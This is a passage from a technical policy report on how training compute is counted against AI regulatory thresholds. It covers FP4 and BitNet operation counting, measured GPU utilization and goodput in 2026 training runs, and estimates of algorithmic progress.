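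### Whether a short operation buys as much capability

Counting operations equally at every precision makes sense only if a low-precision operation contributes about as much to the finished model as a high-precision one. Erben and colleagues rate FP32 only marginally better than FP16 at an equal operation count, and they extend this view to FP8 in their guidance. They cite no experiment for the comparison and don't discuss FP4.

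Kumar and colleagues tested the question directly by training 465 small language models in formats from 3 to 16 bits. They found that low precision has the same effect on loss as removing parameters. A model with N parameters behaves like a model with a smaller number, N_eff:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a and P_kv are the numbers of bits used for the parameters, the activations and the attention step. Each γ is a constant, fitted to the experiments, that measures how sensitive the corresponding part of the model is to rounding.

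The shape of this formula explains why Erben and colleagues can be right about FP16 without being right about FP4. Take 3 as a purely illustrative value for all three constants:

| Bits per number | Effective share of parameters |
|---|---|
| 32 | more than 99.9% |
| 16 | 99% |
| 8 | 81% |
| 4 | 40% |

Halving precision from 32 bits to 16 reduces model performance by almost nothing, but each further halving reduces it by more than the last. The operation count still depends on the full number of parameters, so under this formula an FP4 operation would contribute noticeably less to performance than an FP16 one.

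However, the formula is based on small models. Most of the experiments used models with 30 to 220 million parameters, and the largest test had 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. The rounding method also matters. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula's predictions differed significantly from results at low precision. *QuEST* (2025), which uses a better rounding method, found that 4-bit models gave better results for the resources they used than models at any higher precision. This can be true even if each 4-bit operation is worth less, because each one uses far fewer resources. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes current understanding of the subject as mostly empirical.

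Larger experiments show a much smaller penalty. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in FP8 and once with FP4 rounding. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP8 model scored 62.62% and the FP4 model 62.58%. The FP4 model did slightly better on mathematics and about three points worse on coding, which NVIDIA thinks may be noise. The FP4 model's loss was within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run, and the gap widened to just over 1.5% near the end.

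Agrusa and colleagues measured a gap against BF16 of just under 1.2% for their 8-billion-parameter model and just under 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, both after one trillion tokens. NVIDIA's engineers estimated the gap for the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra during training. They copied the partly trained model at three points, switched the copies to BF16 and trained them on another 74 billion tokens. The gap averaged less than 0.4%, but this is a weaker test because the copies had learned everything before the switch in FP4.

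These gaps can be roughly converted into operations by assuming that loss falls by about 3.4% each time training compute doubles. A developer would then need 8% more operations to make up a gap of 0.4%, and 27% more to make up a gap of 1.2%, so an FP4 operation would be worth between 79% and 92% of a BF16 one. The discount would be larger for frontier models if each doubling reduces their loss by less. It may also be smaller than the loss figures suggest. When NVIDIA switched Nemotron 3 Super to FP8 shortly before the final phase of training, the loss improved but its scores on practical tasks did not.

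Another risk is that low precision limits how much a model can learn from more data. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* finds that, in low precision, extra tokens eventually make a model worse, and that a format with more bits postpones this point. If that happened in a large FP4 run, the last operations would count toward the legal total while making the model less capable. Nemotron 3 Ultra shows no sign of it so far. Just after the switch to BF16, the gap was 0.27% at 5 trillion tokens, 0.28% at 10 trillion and 0.25% at 16 trillion.

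Agrusa and colleagues give a reason to trust the long runs more than the small ones. In their experiments, the ranking of different FP4 methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Kumar and colleagues trained their models on less data than that. Overall, the evidence supports treating FP32, FP16 and FP8 operations as nearly equal, and FP4 operations as worth somewhat less when developers use the best current methods. The discount is probably no larger than the 30% error that the Commission already allows in developers' estimates.

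Switching between two number formats with the same number of bits can act as an algorithmic gain if it reduces the tokens, and therefore the operations, needed to train a model. According to NVIDIA, models trained in NVFP4 reach the same accuracy with significantly fewer tokens than models trained in MXFP4, the other main FP4 format, in which 32 numbers share a coarser scale.

### Why the threshold arrives sooner

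Under equal counting, low-precision training makes it harder for any developer that keeps its chips running to stay below a compute threshold, although people sometimes assume it helps. The table shows the effect for a cluster that needs 60 days to perform 10^25 operations in BF16, assuming that the chips achieve the same utilization in FP8.

| Format | Days to reach 10^25 operations | Operations in 60 days |
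|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 60 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| FP8, at twice the BF16 speed | 30 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| FP4, with the 42% gain from MLPerf | 21 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| FP4, at twice the FP8 speed | 15 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

A developer that reaches the EU threshold after 60 days of training in BF16 would reach it in the third or fourth week if it trained in FP4 instead, on the same chips and for the same rent.

Most of the extra operations improve the model. Even with the discount estimated above, 2.8 × 10^25 FP4 operations are worth about 2.2 to 2.6 × 10^25 BF16 operations. The developer therefore crosses the threshold because its model is much stronger than the one it could have trained in BF16. Counting FP4 and BF16 operations equally misclassifies models only near the threshold, where an FP4 model just above 10^25 may be slightly weaker than a BF16 model just below it.

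Using the wrong peak speed would cause a much larger error. If a developer measures utilization against the FP4 peak but enters the BF16 peak into the hardware formula, the total comes out four times too low on a GB200 and six times too low on a GB300. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations would appear as 1.25 × 10^25 on the GB200 and as 8.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, on the GB300. With FP8 the same mistake lowers the total only by a factor of two, so regulators have more reason to ask for the number format as developers move to FP4.

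### BitNet and the coefficient of 0.16

Erben and colleagues make one exception to equal counting, for BitNet, a design that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. BitNet stores each parameter as a single bit, so a chip can replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual formula, 6 × P × D, could fall to as little as 0.16 × P × D for large models of this kind.

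This number comes from energy use. For a model with 30 billion parameters, a multiplication and an addition in FP16 take 7.66 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the BitNet equivalents take 0.20. The ratio is 38.3, and 6 ÷ 38.3 is about 0.16.

This conflicts with their rule that all operations count equally. Shorter numbers generally take less energy to multiply, so a formula based on energy would also discount FP16, FP8 and FP4. Erben and colleagues give these formats no discount because they hold that capability depends on the number of operations. To justify a coefficient of 0.16, they would need evidence that a BitNet operation contributes about a fortieth as much to the finished model, which an energy measurement can't provide.

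The figures also describe inference, the work of running a finished model. Erben and colleagues' footnote refers to "inference compute", but their main text applies the result to training. Kumar and colleagues cite BitNet as an example of rounding only the parameters, which doesn't reduce the compute needed for pretraining. On ordinary chips, the software converts the one-bit parameters to a longer format before multiplying, so the coefficient stays at six.

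Even on a chip designed for one-bit parameters, the count would stay far above 0.16. Training uses three matrix multiplications, and each takes two operations per parameter and token, a multiplication and an addition. The first multiplies inputs by parameters, the second multiplies gradients by parameters, and the third multiplies gradients by inputs. One-bit parameters could reduce the first two to additions alone, but the third doesn't involve the parameters and would still take both operations, for a total of four. Erben and colleagues sensibly recommend counting the operations that such a model actually performs, which gives a coefficient of about four.

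The difference is large enough to keep a frontier model below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations by the standard formula. With the reduced coefficient, a one-bit model of the same size, trained on the same data, would count as 1.0 × 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold. A developer could perform up to 3.75 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times the American thresholds, before its official total reached the EU threshold.

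Comparing the two estimation methods would expose the discrepancy, because the hardware formula would still give about 3.8 × 10^25 for the one-bit model. But Erben and colleagues propose using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that stays close to the smaller number when the two are far apart. The harmonic mean of 3.8 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^24 is about 2 × 10^24, so the model would remain well below the threshold.

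The Commission's equal-counting rule doesn't allow an energy discount in the EU. The laws in California and New York don't specify how to count operations in different formats, so a developer there could cite the 0.16 figure from a study published by the Commission's research centre.

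## Utilization measured in production training runs

Benchmarks leave out most of what slows a training run that lasts for weeks. Published utilization figures for individual runs range from about 20% to 56% of the chips' peak performance, and the average across all of a company's chips is usually lower. Two large runs from 2026 reached only about 20%, so some developers could get several times as many operations from the chips they already have.

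### Busy time, utilization and goodput

Engineers describe how well a cluster is working with three different measures, which news reports often confuse.

Busy time, which monitoring tools often label "GPU utilization", is the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all. The chip that Horace He timed as it doubled numbers was busy throughout but ran at about 2% of its maximum speed. The same can happen in training. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) reports that when chips are waiting for memory, busy time can stay high while MFU drops.

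MFU is a run's speed as a share of the chips' peak, and goodput is the share of the run's total time that produces progress the developer keeps. If a run crashes and has to repeat six hours of training, its goodput falls, even if its MFU during those hours was normal.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) combines the last two measures in one formula:

C_cost = C_model ÷ (MFU × goodput)

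C_model is the number of operations the model needs, and C_cost is the number the chips could have performed at peak speed while the run occupied them. A model that needs 10^25 operations, trained at 20% MFU and 90% goodput, has a C_cost of 5.6 × 10^25. On 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, the run takes 31 days. Only C_model counts toward an operations threshold, although the developer's bill depends on C_cost.

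### Published figures for single runs

According to NVIDIA (2026), Google introduced MFU in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a large language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists PaLM at 46% and recommends aiming for more than 40%. *MegaScale* reached 55% in ByteDance's largest test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, reports 56% on a much smaller cluster.

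The 2026 figures are lower. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives about 20% for MAI-Base-1, the base for Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for Reflection AI's Beam. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a benchmark of DeepSeek-V3's design in which each H100 performed 368 trillion operations per second, or 37% of its 16-bit peak.

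| Year | Run | Chips | Number format | Model type | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | Dense | 46% |
| 2024 | MegaScale (test) | 12,288 | Not stated | Dense | 55% |
| 2025 | *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100 | BF16 | Dense | 56% |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 design (benchmark) | 1,024 H100 | FP8 | Mixture of experts | 37% |
| 2026 | MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 GB200 | FP8, BF16 and FP32 | Mixture of experts | 20% |
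| 2026 | Beam | 6,144 GB300 | Not stated | Mixture of experts | 21% |

A dense model uses its whole network for every token. All three 2026 figures are shares of the 16-bit peak, even where the chips did some of the work in FP8. The DeepSeek-V3 benchmark reached only 19% of the FP8 peak.

Beam's 21% utilization figure covers only steady running. Training was slow for a while after each restart, and including those periods lowers the average to 18%. Developers don't always specify which kind of average they report.

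### How Microsoft's run lost its time

MAI-Base-1 has about 35 billion active parameters, and Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. The run's goodput was 90.0%, and its total overhead was 51 hours, so it must have lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. Microsoft AI lists the main causes:

- For 18 hours' worth of overhead, the run was going more slowly than normal because of checkpointing (saving copies of the model), network problems, memory pressure or failing hardware.
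- For 14 hours, it wasn't training at all.
- For 6.5 hours, it was repeating steps after going back to a saved copy.

These add up to 38.5 hours, and the remaining 12.5 have no published explanation. Microsoft defines goodput as ideal duration divided by actual duration, so slow running also counts as lost time. Without the 18 hours of slow running, goodput would have been about 94%. Comparing this run with one whose developer counts only crashes and repeated steps would therefore make Microsoft's run look worse than it was. Multiplying its 90% goodput by an MFU that already included the slow periods would count those periods twice.

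Perfect goodput would have saved only the 51 hours, a gain of about 11%. Utilization left far more room for improvement, although some of the loss was deliberate. Microsoft wanted runs with the same settings to produce bit-for-bit identical models, because this makes errors easier to find. Its engineers therefore turned off a network feature that speeds up communication and used slower versions of some calculations.

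The usual shortcut gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations for pretraining. Later training on another 3.55 trillion tokens brings the total to about 7.0 × 10^24, not counting reinforcement learning, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. If Microsoft had reached 40% MFU and used the extra speed to process more data, the same chips would have performed about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in the same three weeks of pretraining, enough to cross the threshold.

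A careless estimate that assumed the 50% utilization from the European Commission's worked example would also put the model over the threshold. The hardware formula would then give 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the pretraining run, three times the shortcut's figure.

### What chip counters found in 608 jobs

Developers usually calculate MFU from a formula for their model's operations, so a mistake in the formula goes straight into the result. In a study from May 2026, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, tested a way to estimate utilization without a formula. Their method uses two readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide:

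utilization ≈ share of cycles in which the matrix circuits are active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the matrix circuits are active for 30% of cycles and the clock runs at 1,400 of a possible 1,830 megahertz, utilization is about 23%. The result doesn't depend on the number format or the model's design.

Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA first tested the method on matrix multiplications of known size. Its estimates were usually within one to three percentage points of the correct value, and typically slightly too high because chips pad awkwardly sized matrices with zeros and multiply those too. They then compared its estimates with the MFU that the training software reported for 608 jobs, which an NVIDIA research group ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025.

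The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from the software, but individual jobs often disagreed. The typical gap was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average value. The correlation between the two measures was 0.53, and it rose to 0.78 after Pedersen and colleagues removed 82 jobs in which the software had miscounted the model's operations.

One of those jobs, a mixture-of-experts model on 288 chips, had a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the best jobs in the company, but the counters measured 26%. The software had assumed that each expert worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, but the model first compressed them to 512. Correcting the formula lowered the reported figure to 18%.

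The 0.78 therefore somewhat overstates how well the two measures agree. Pedersen and colleagues looked for mistakes only in the jobs where the measures disagreed most, so any mistakes in the other jobs stayed in the comparison. Correcting the formula for the 288-chip job still left a gap of seven points. The method was more accurate on large jobs. The average error was below five points for every group of jobs with 768 or more chips, compared with about 12 points for jobs with 16 chips. Since any run near a legal threshold uses thousands of chips, the errors on small jobs matter less for regulation.

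The counters also include repeated work. In another case, an image and video model had a reported MFU of 26%, but the counters gave 34%. The developers had recomputed intermediate results to save memory, and their formula left out the recomputation. The 26% was the correct MFU and the 34% was the hardware utilization, although Pedersen and colleagues treat the 26% as an undercount. An operations total based on the counters would be about 30% higher than the total the European Commission's rules require.

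The study also gives some idea of how typical the published figures are. NVIDIA's internal reviewers regarded 35–50% as healthy, but training jobs across a group of the company's large clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. Only a fifth of the work on those clusters had a reported MFU. In December 2026, NVIDIA put the average for general language-model training at 17.2% and the best-tuned runs at 30–40%. The average covers 54.8 million chip-hours, but it comes from an AI-generated summary of the company's findings.

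Published figures above 40% probably describe unusually good runs, because developers choose which results to publish and have little reason to advertise a bad one. Errors add to this bias, since overcounting a run's operations makes it look impressive, while undercounting makes it look not worth reporting. NVIDIA's own jobs aren't a random sample either, as many were research experiments that nobody had spent time tuning. One 256-chip experiment had a debugging option left on by mistake, and turning it off raised utilization by a factor of 2.5.

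### xAI's 11%

Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* compares the 11% utilization given in an internal xAI memo with 43% for Meta and 46% for Google. It also reports that xAI aims for 50% but has given no date.

The comparison is misleading because a fleet of chips does many things besides one large training run. Google's 46% matches the figure for PaLM, a single run from 2022, and Meta's 43% probably also comes from a single run, the training of Llama 3 405B. The Information explains that researchers use chips in bursts because they pause between experiments to study the results and decide what to try next.

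Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Over slightly different periods, the share was 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Denain and Wu expect this work to have lower utilization because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

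Suppose a company uses a fifth of its chip-hours for a pretraining run at 40% MFU and the rest for research that averages 4%. Its fleet average would be 11.2%. The memo's figure could thus describe a company whose main runs are as efficient as anyone else's or one whose runs are all inefficient, and the published accounts don't show which.

NVIDIA's own averages of 17–20% are a fairer comparison for xAI's 11%, which is still poor but no longer looks like a quarter of what its competitors achieve. The researcher at a rival company who spoke to The Information still called it "appallingly low", and xAI did have equipment problems. Its parent company, SpaceX, later rented the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic after struggling with slow connections and a mixture of chip generations, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

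A fleet-wide average of 50% seems very ambitious. It would be 4.5 times the memo's figure and higher than PaLM's, and very few individual published runs have exceeded it. The target is more realistic if it refers only to large pretraining runs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The lower figures for 2026 coincide with a shift from dense models to mixtures of experts. Microsoft's account of developing MAI-Base-1 on GB200 chips shows how the design affects utilization. One version had 192 experts and ran at 22% MFU. For the next, the engineers increased the number of experts to 512, made the matrices inside each expert smaller and doubled the cluster to 8,192 chips. MFU fell to 16%, because the chips spent more time starting small calculations. Faster attention code and other software work brought it back up to 20%. The final version was larger and started at 18%, which the engineers again raised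 to about 20%.

The experts may not account for the whole drop in utilization, because the cluster grew at the same time. Microsoft AI estimates that the early GB200 version would have needed 1.69 times as much training compute to match the quality of the final design. Allowing for the fall in MFU from 22% to 20%, the final design still got about 1.5 times as much out of each chip-hour.

Developers sometimes give up a little of that algorithmic gain to keep their chips busy. Microsoft alternated mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones. An alternative with experts in every layer would have needed about 3% fewer operations for the same quality, but Microsoft's layout took 18% less time. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* reports a similar result for two test models. One learned more per operation, but the other ran at a higher MFU and was ahead per chip-hour by the later part of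 training. Developers who pay for chip time therefore have a reason to choose designs that perform slightly more operations, which raises the total counted toward an operations threshold.

Newer chips and shorter number formats also lower utilization because they raise peak throughput. Pedersen and colleagues followed a mixture-of-experts run on 6,144 GB200s for 711 hours. The run normally used a mix of FP4, FP8 and BF16, but the engineers sometimes switched to BF16 alone to debug. The chips performed about the same number of operations per second either way, so utilization was higher in BF16 only because the peak was lower. The lower-precision formats apparently gave no extra speed in this run, probably because something other than arithmetic limited it.

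A well-tuned mixture-of-experts model can still achieve good utilization. In the Megatron Core benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3's design reached 1,048 trillion operations per second on each GB200, or 42% of the 16-bit peak. That is about twice what Microsoft got from the same kind of chip in a real training run. Mixture-of-experts designs lower utilization, but it looks like engineers can close most of the gap.

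### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning probably reduces utilization more than mixture-of-experts designs do. The model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and its parameters are then updated based on how well those attempts did. Generating text takes longer per operation than updating the parameters because the chips spend more of their time fetching data from memory. In many systems the two stages also take turns, so the chips assigned to one sit idle during the other.

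*Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training* (Tarre, 2026) reports that chips doing reinforcement learning were busy about 40% of the time in Google Cloud's early benchmarks. Google's new software raised this to 70% by letting a second job use the chips while the first one pauses. These figures measure how often the chips were busy, not model FLOPs utilization (MFU), so they can't be compared with PaLM's 46% MFU. The gain comes from running two jobs on the same chips, and neither job necessarily finishes sooner.

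Few developers publish an MFU for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. This wide range mattered little when reinforcement learning was a small addition to pretraining. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning now generally uses more compute than pretraining.

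Whether Beam exceeds the EU threshold depends on its utilization during reinforcement learning. Reflection AI pretrained the model on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for another four, Lambert reports. At 18% of the 16-bit peak, pretraining took at most 6.0 × 10^24 operations. The second stage had a theoretical maximum of 5.7 × 10^25. If its MFU was 1%, it added only 5.7 × 10^23 operations, and the model is well below the threshold. If it was 10%, the total is about 1.2 × 10^25. The model crosses the threshold at about 7%, which is within both of Denain and Wu's ranges, so an outsider can't tell from the number of chips and weeks whether Beam is in scope.

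Better software for reinforcement learning alone could therefore push this kind of model across the threshold. Raising the MFU of that stage from 5% to 10% would add 2.9 × 10^24 operations, nearly half the pretraining total, if Reflection AI used the time saved for more rollouts.

### How much further utilization can rise

Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so raising it can speed up a run at 40% by at most a factor of 2.5. The practical limit is lower. *Deep Ignorance* puts it at 794.5 trillion operations per second for an H100, about 80% of the chip's 16-bit peak. By this measure, its run at 56% utilization had already reached 70% of the achievable speed.

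| MFU now | Largest possible gain at 100% | Largest possible gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9.1 times | 7.3 times |
| 20% | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 56% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |

A developer can make the gain from higher utilization only once. If utilization rose 27% a year, the rate NVIDIA's software achieved on the GPT-3 benchmark, a run at 40% would reach the 80% limit in about three years, and the trend would have to stop. The developers with the lowest utilization now, including some of the largest, have the most to gain.

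The 100% limit holds only if the peak matches the number format. Many developers use the 16-bit peak for FP8 and FP4 runs to compare them with older runs. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) does this and states that its results are not utilization of the FP8 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) treats its percentages as a measure of training speed, not of how fully the chips are occupied. Measured against the 16-bit peak, a very good FP4 run could exceed 100%.

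Pedersen and colleagues solve this by averaging the peaks, weighted by the share of operations in each format. If a GB200 did half its operations in BF16 and half in FP8, its combined peak would be 3.3 × 10^15 operations per second, compared with 2.5 × 10^15 for BF16 alone. With that split, MAI-Base-1's MFU would be 15% instead of 20%, and its largest possible gain would be 6.7 times instead of five.

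New chips also create room for improvement, because software tuned for one generation often runs poorly on the next. Microsoft had to write its own attention code for the GB200 because the existing code ran inefficiently on that chip. Some of the utilization gains developers report on new chips only recover utilization lost in the switch.

For a developer at 40% utilization with a fixed cluster and training time, better utilization can push a model over the EU threshold only if the model would otherwise have used at least 4 × 10^24 operations, or 5 × 10^24 under the practical limit. For a developer at 20%, the minimum under the practical limit is 2.5 × 10^24.

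## Systems gains compared with hardware and algorithmic progress

Utilization has a ceiling, but developers can also train stronger models by buying more chips, running them for longer, switching to faster ones or finding methods that need fewer operations. Systems gains are smaller than any of these over the long run. Since 2020, they have probably let the same chips do two to three times as much training. If long-run trends held over those six years, developers increased the chip-time used in their largest runs about 300-fold, and better algorithms and data cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of roughly 90 to 500.

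### How the eight-month halving time leaves out utilization

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

They collected results for 231 language models on standard test texts and started from the scaling law in the Chinchilla study:

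L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, and that both effects grow at a steady annual rate. They looked for the growth rates that best explained why newer models outperform older ones of the same size.

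Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up. If better methods doubled the effective number of parameters every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12 months, effective compute would double every eight:

1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/12) = 8

Those two inputs are only an illustration. The preferred version of the model gave 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

This calculation does not use the number of chips, the length of the run, the number format or utilization, so a faster run of the same model on the same data leaves the estimate unchanged. Ho and colleagues list FlashAttention among the algorithmic improvements in their introduction, but their method does not count it because it produces identical results from the same parameters and tokens. If a developer uses the saved time to train a larger model, the gain appears as growth in compute. Measures in hours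 or dollars include such gains, along with those from cheaper chips and better data.

The eight-month halving time is also less certain than its frequent use suggests. Extrapolated over nine years, it implies a 22,000-fold gain, which Ho and colleagues never observed directly. Their method treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too fast. At that upper limit, the halving time would be six years.

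### Later estimates

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate results, because the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76.

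Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes using the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and its predecessor, the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gives a 352-fold advantage. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla recipe and 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. This total depends on extrapolating more than 10,000-fold beyond their largest experiments, which used about 10^18 operations.

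Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers improve by about 63% a year as they grow when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two. Nobody near a legal threshold trains LSTMs, so a rate based on them may overstate how fast a threshold is eroding now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly objects to the common practice of crediting algorithms with all gains that compute growth doesn't explain, because some of those gains appear only at large scale.

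Studies of recent models still find fast progress, however. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Matching a late-2024 score on MMLU-Pro would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023, which works out at about 3.5-fold a year. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and report that the compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. They name Llama 2 70B, which used 8.4 × 10^23 operations, as the early leader, and 5,000 times that would be about 4 × 10^27. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have probably passed 10^26.

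| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Benchmark scores, 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training in 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Some estimates are higher still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line, for each level of capability, through the models that reached that level with the least compute at the time. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. Such lines often rest on very few models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and which performed about as well with a fifth of the compute.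 Extended over a year, that one-month gain would imply a 5^12-fold, or 244-million-fold, improvement.

Ho suspects that better data, including text generated by stronger models, explains much of the recent progress. A small model that learns from a large one needs little compute of its own, and researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the large one. The European Commission's rules leave it out too, so distillation lowers a model's legal total for the same reason that it inflates these estimates.

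### Sixteen innovations that operation counts miss

Barnett (2025) gives a sense of how much engineering effort these studies leave out. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, sorts them into six categories and marks those that perform the same mathematics more efficiently.

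| Category | Innovations | Mathematically equivalent to the older method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling training | 9 | 9 | Pipeline parallelism |
| Efficiencies | 7 | 4 | FlashAttention |
| Architecture | 8 | 0 | The transformer |
| Training method | 6 | 0 | The AdamW optimizer |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 0 | Removing duplicate text |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | Chinchilla |

The table's top two categories contain 16 of the 36 innovations. Thirteen give the same answer as the methods they replaced, and the other three concern 8-bit number formats, which don't change the number of operations. An estimate like Ho and colleagues' would not include gains from any of these 16.

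A list of techniques doesn't show how large each gain was, or that many of them make a run possible rather than faster. A model that doesn't fit on one chip can't train without some way of dividing it, so there is no slower run to compare with. In Narayanan and colleagues' test, quadrupling the number of chips barely shortened training when the work was divided poorly. Some of the growth that statistical studies credit to larger clusters therefore depends on parallelism software, and utilization alone understates the contribution of systems work.

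### What drives the growth in training compute

The training compute of the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI split this growth into components and fitted a trend to each, using leading models released since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold |
| The three multiplied together | 3.65-fold |
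| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the combined growth, run length for a third and chip speed for the rest. The number of chips multiplied by run length is chip-time, which developers have to pay for and which grew 2.6-fold a year.

Utilization is the fourth factor in the hardware formula, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models. Among those, it rose 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. That would account for about 7% of the growth in compute, but Epoch AI left it out of the main breakdown because the sample and the trend were both small. Epoch AI attributes the gap between 3.65 and 4.17 to each factor being missing for a different set of models, rather than to the omission of utilization. For models where all three of the other factors are known, their product grows 4.27-fold, about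 the same as training compute.

The same trends suggest that efficiency contributes little to companies reaching a capacity threshold. According to Epoch AI, the speed of the leading AI supercomputers has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2019, close to the 2.4-fold that more and faster chips alone would produce. Epoch AI warns that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Utilization would then account for a larger share of the remaining growth.

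### The falling cost of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a small case in which the price of chips, the number of operations and utilization can be partly separated. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that training the original model in 2019 took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026, the nanochat project, run by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with eight H100s in 3.04 hours, for about $73. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data for the 600-fold drop in cost, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

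nanochat recorded 4.33 × 10^19 operations for that run. OpenAI did not publish a total for GPT-2, but Karpathy puts its training data at 100 billion tokens. With 1.5 billion parameters, the usual shortcut gives 9 × 10^20. The TPU's peak was about 420 trillion operations per second, and the H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 9.0 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 21-fold |
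| Price of 10^18 operations at peak speed | $5.29 | $0.84 | 6.3-fold |
| Share of 16-bit peak achieved | 11% | 50% | 4.5-fold |
| Total cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590-fold |

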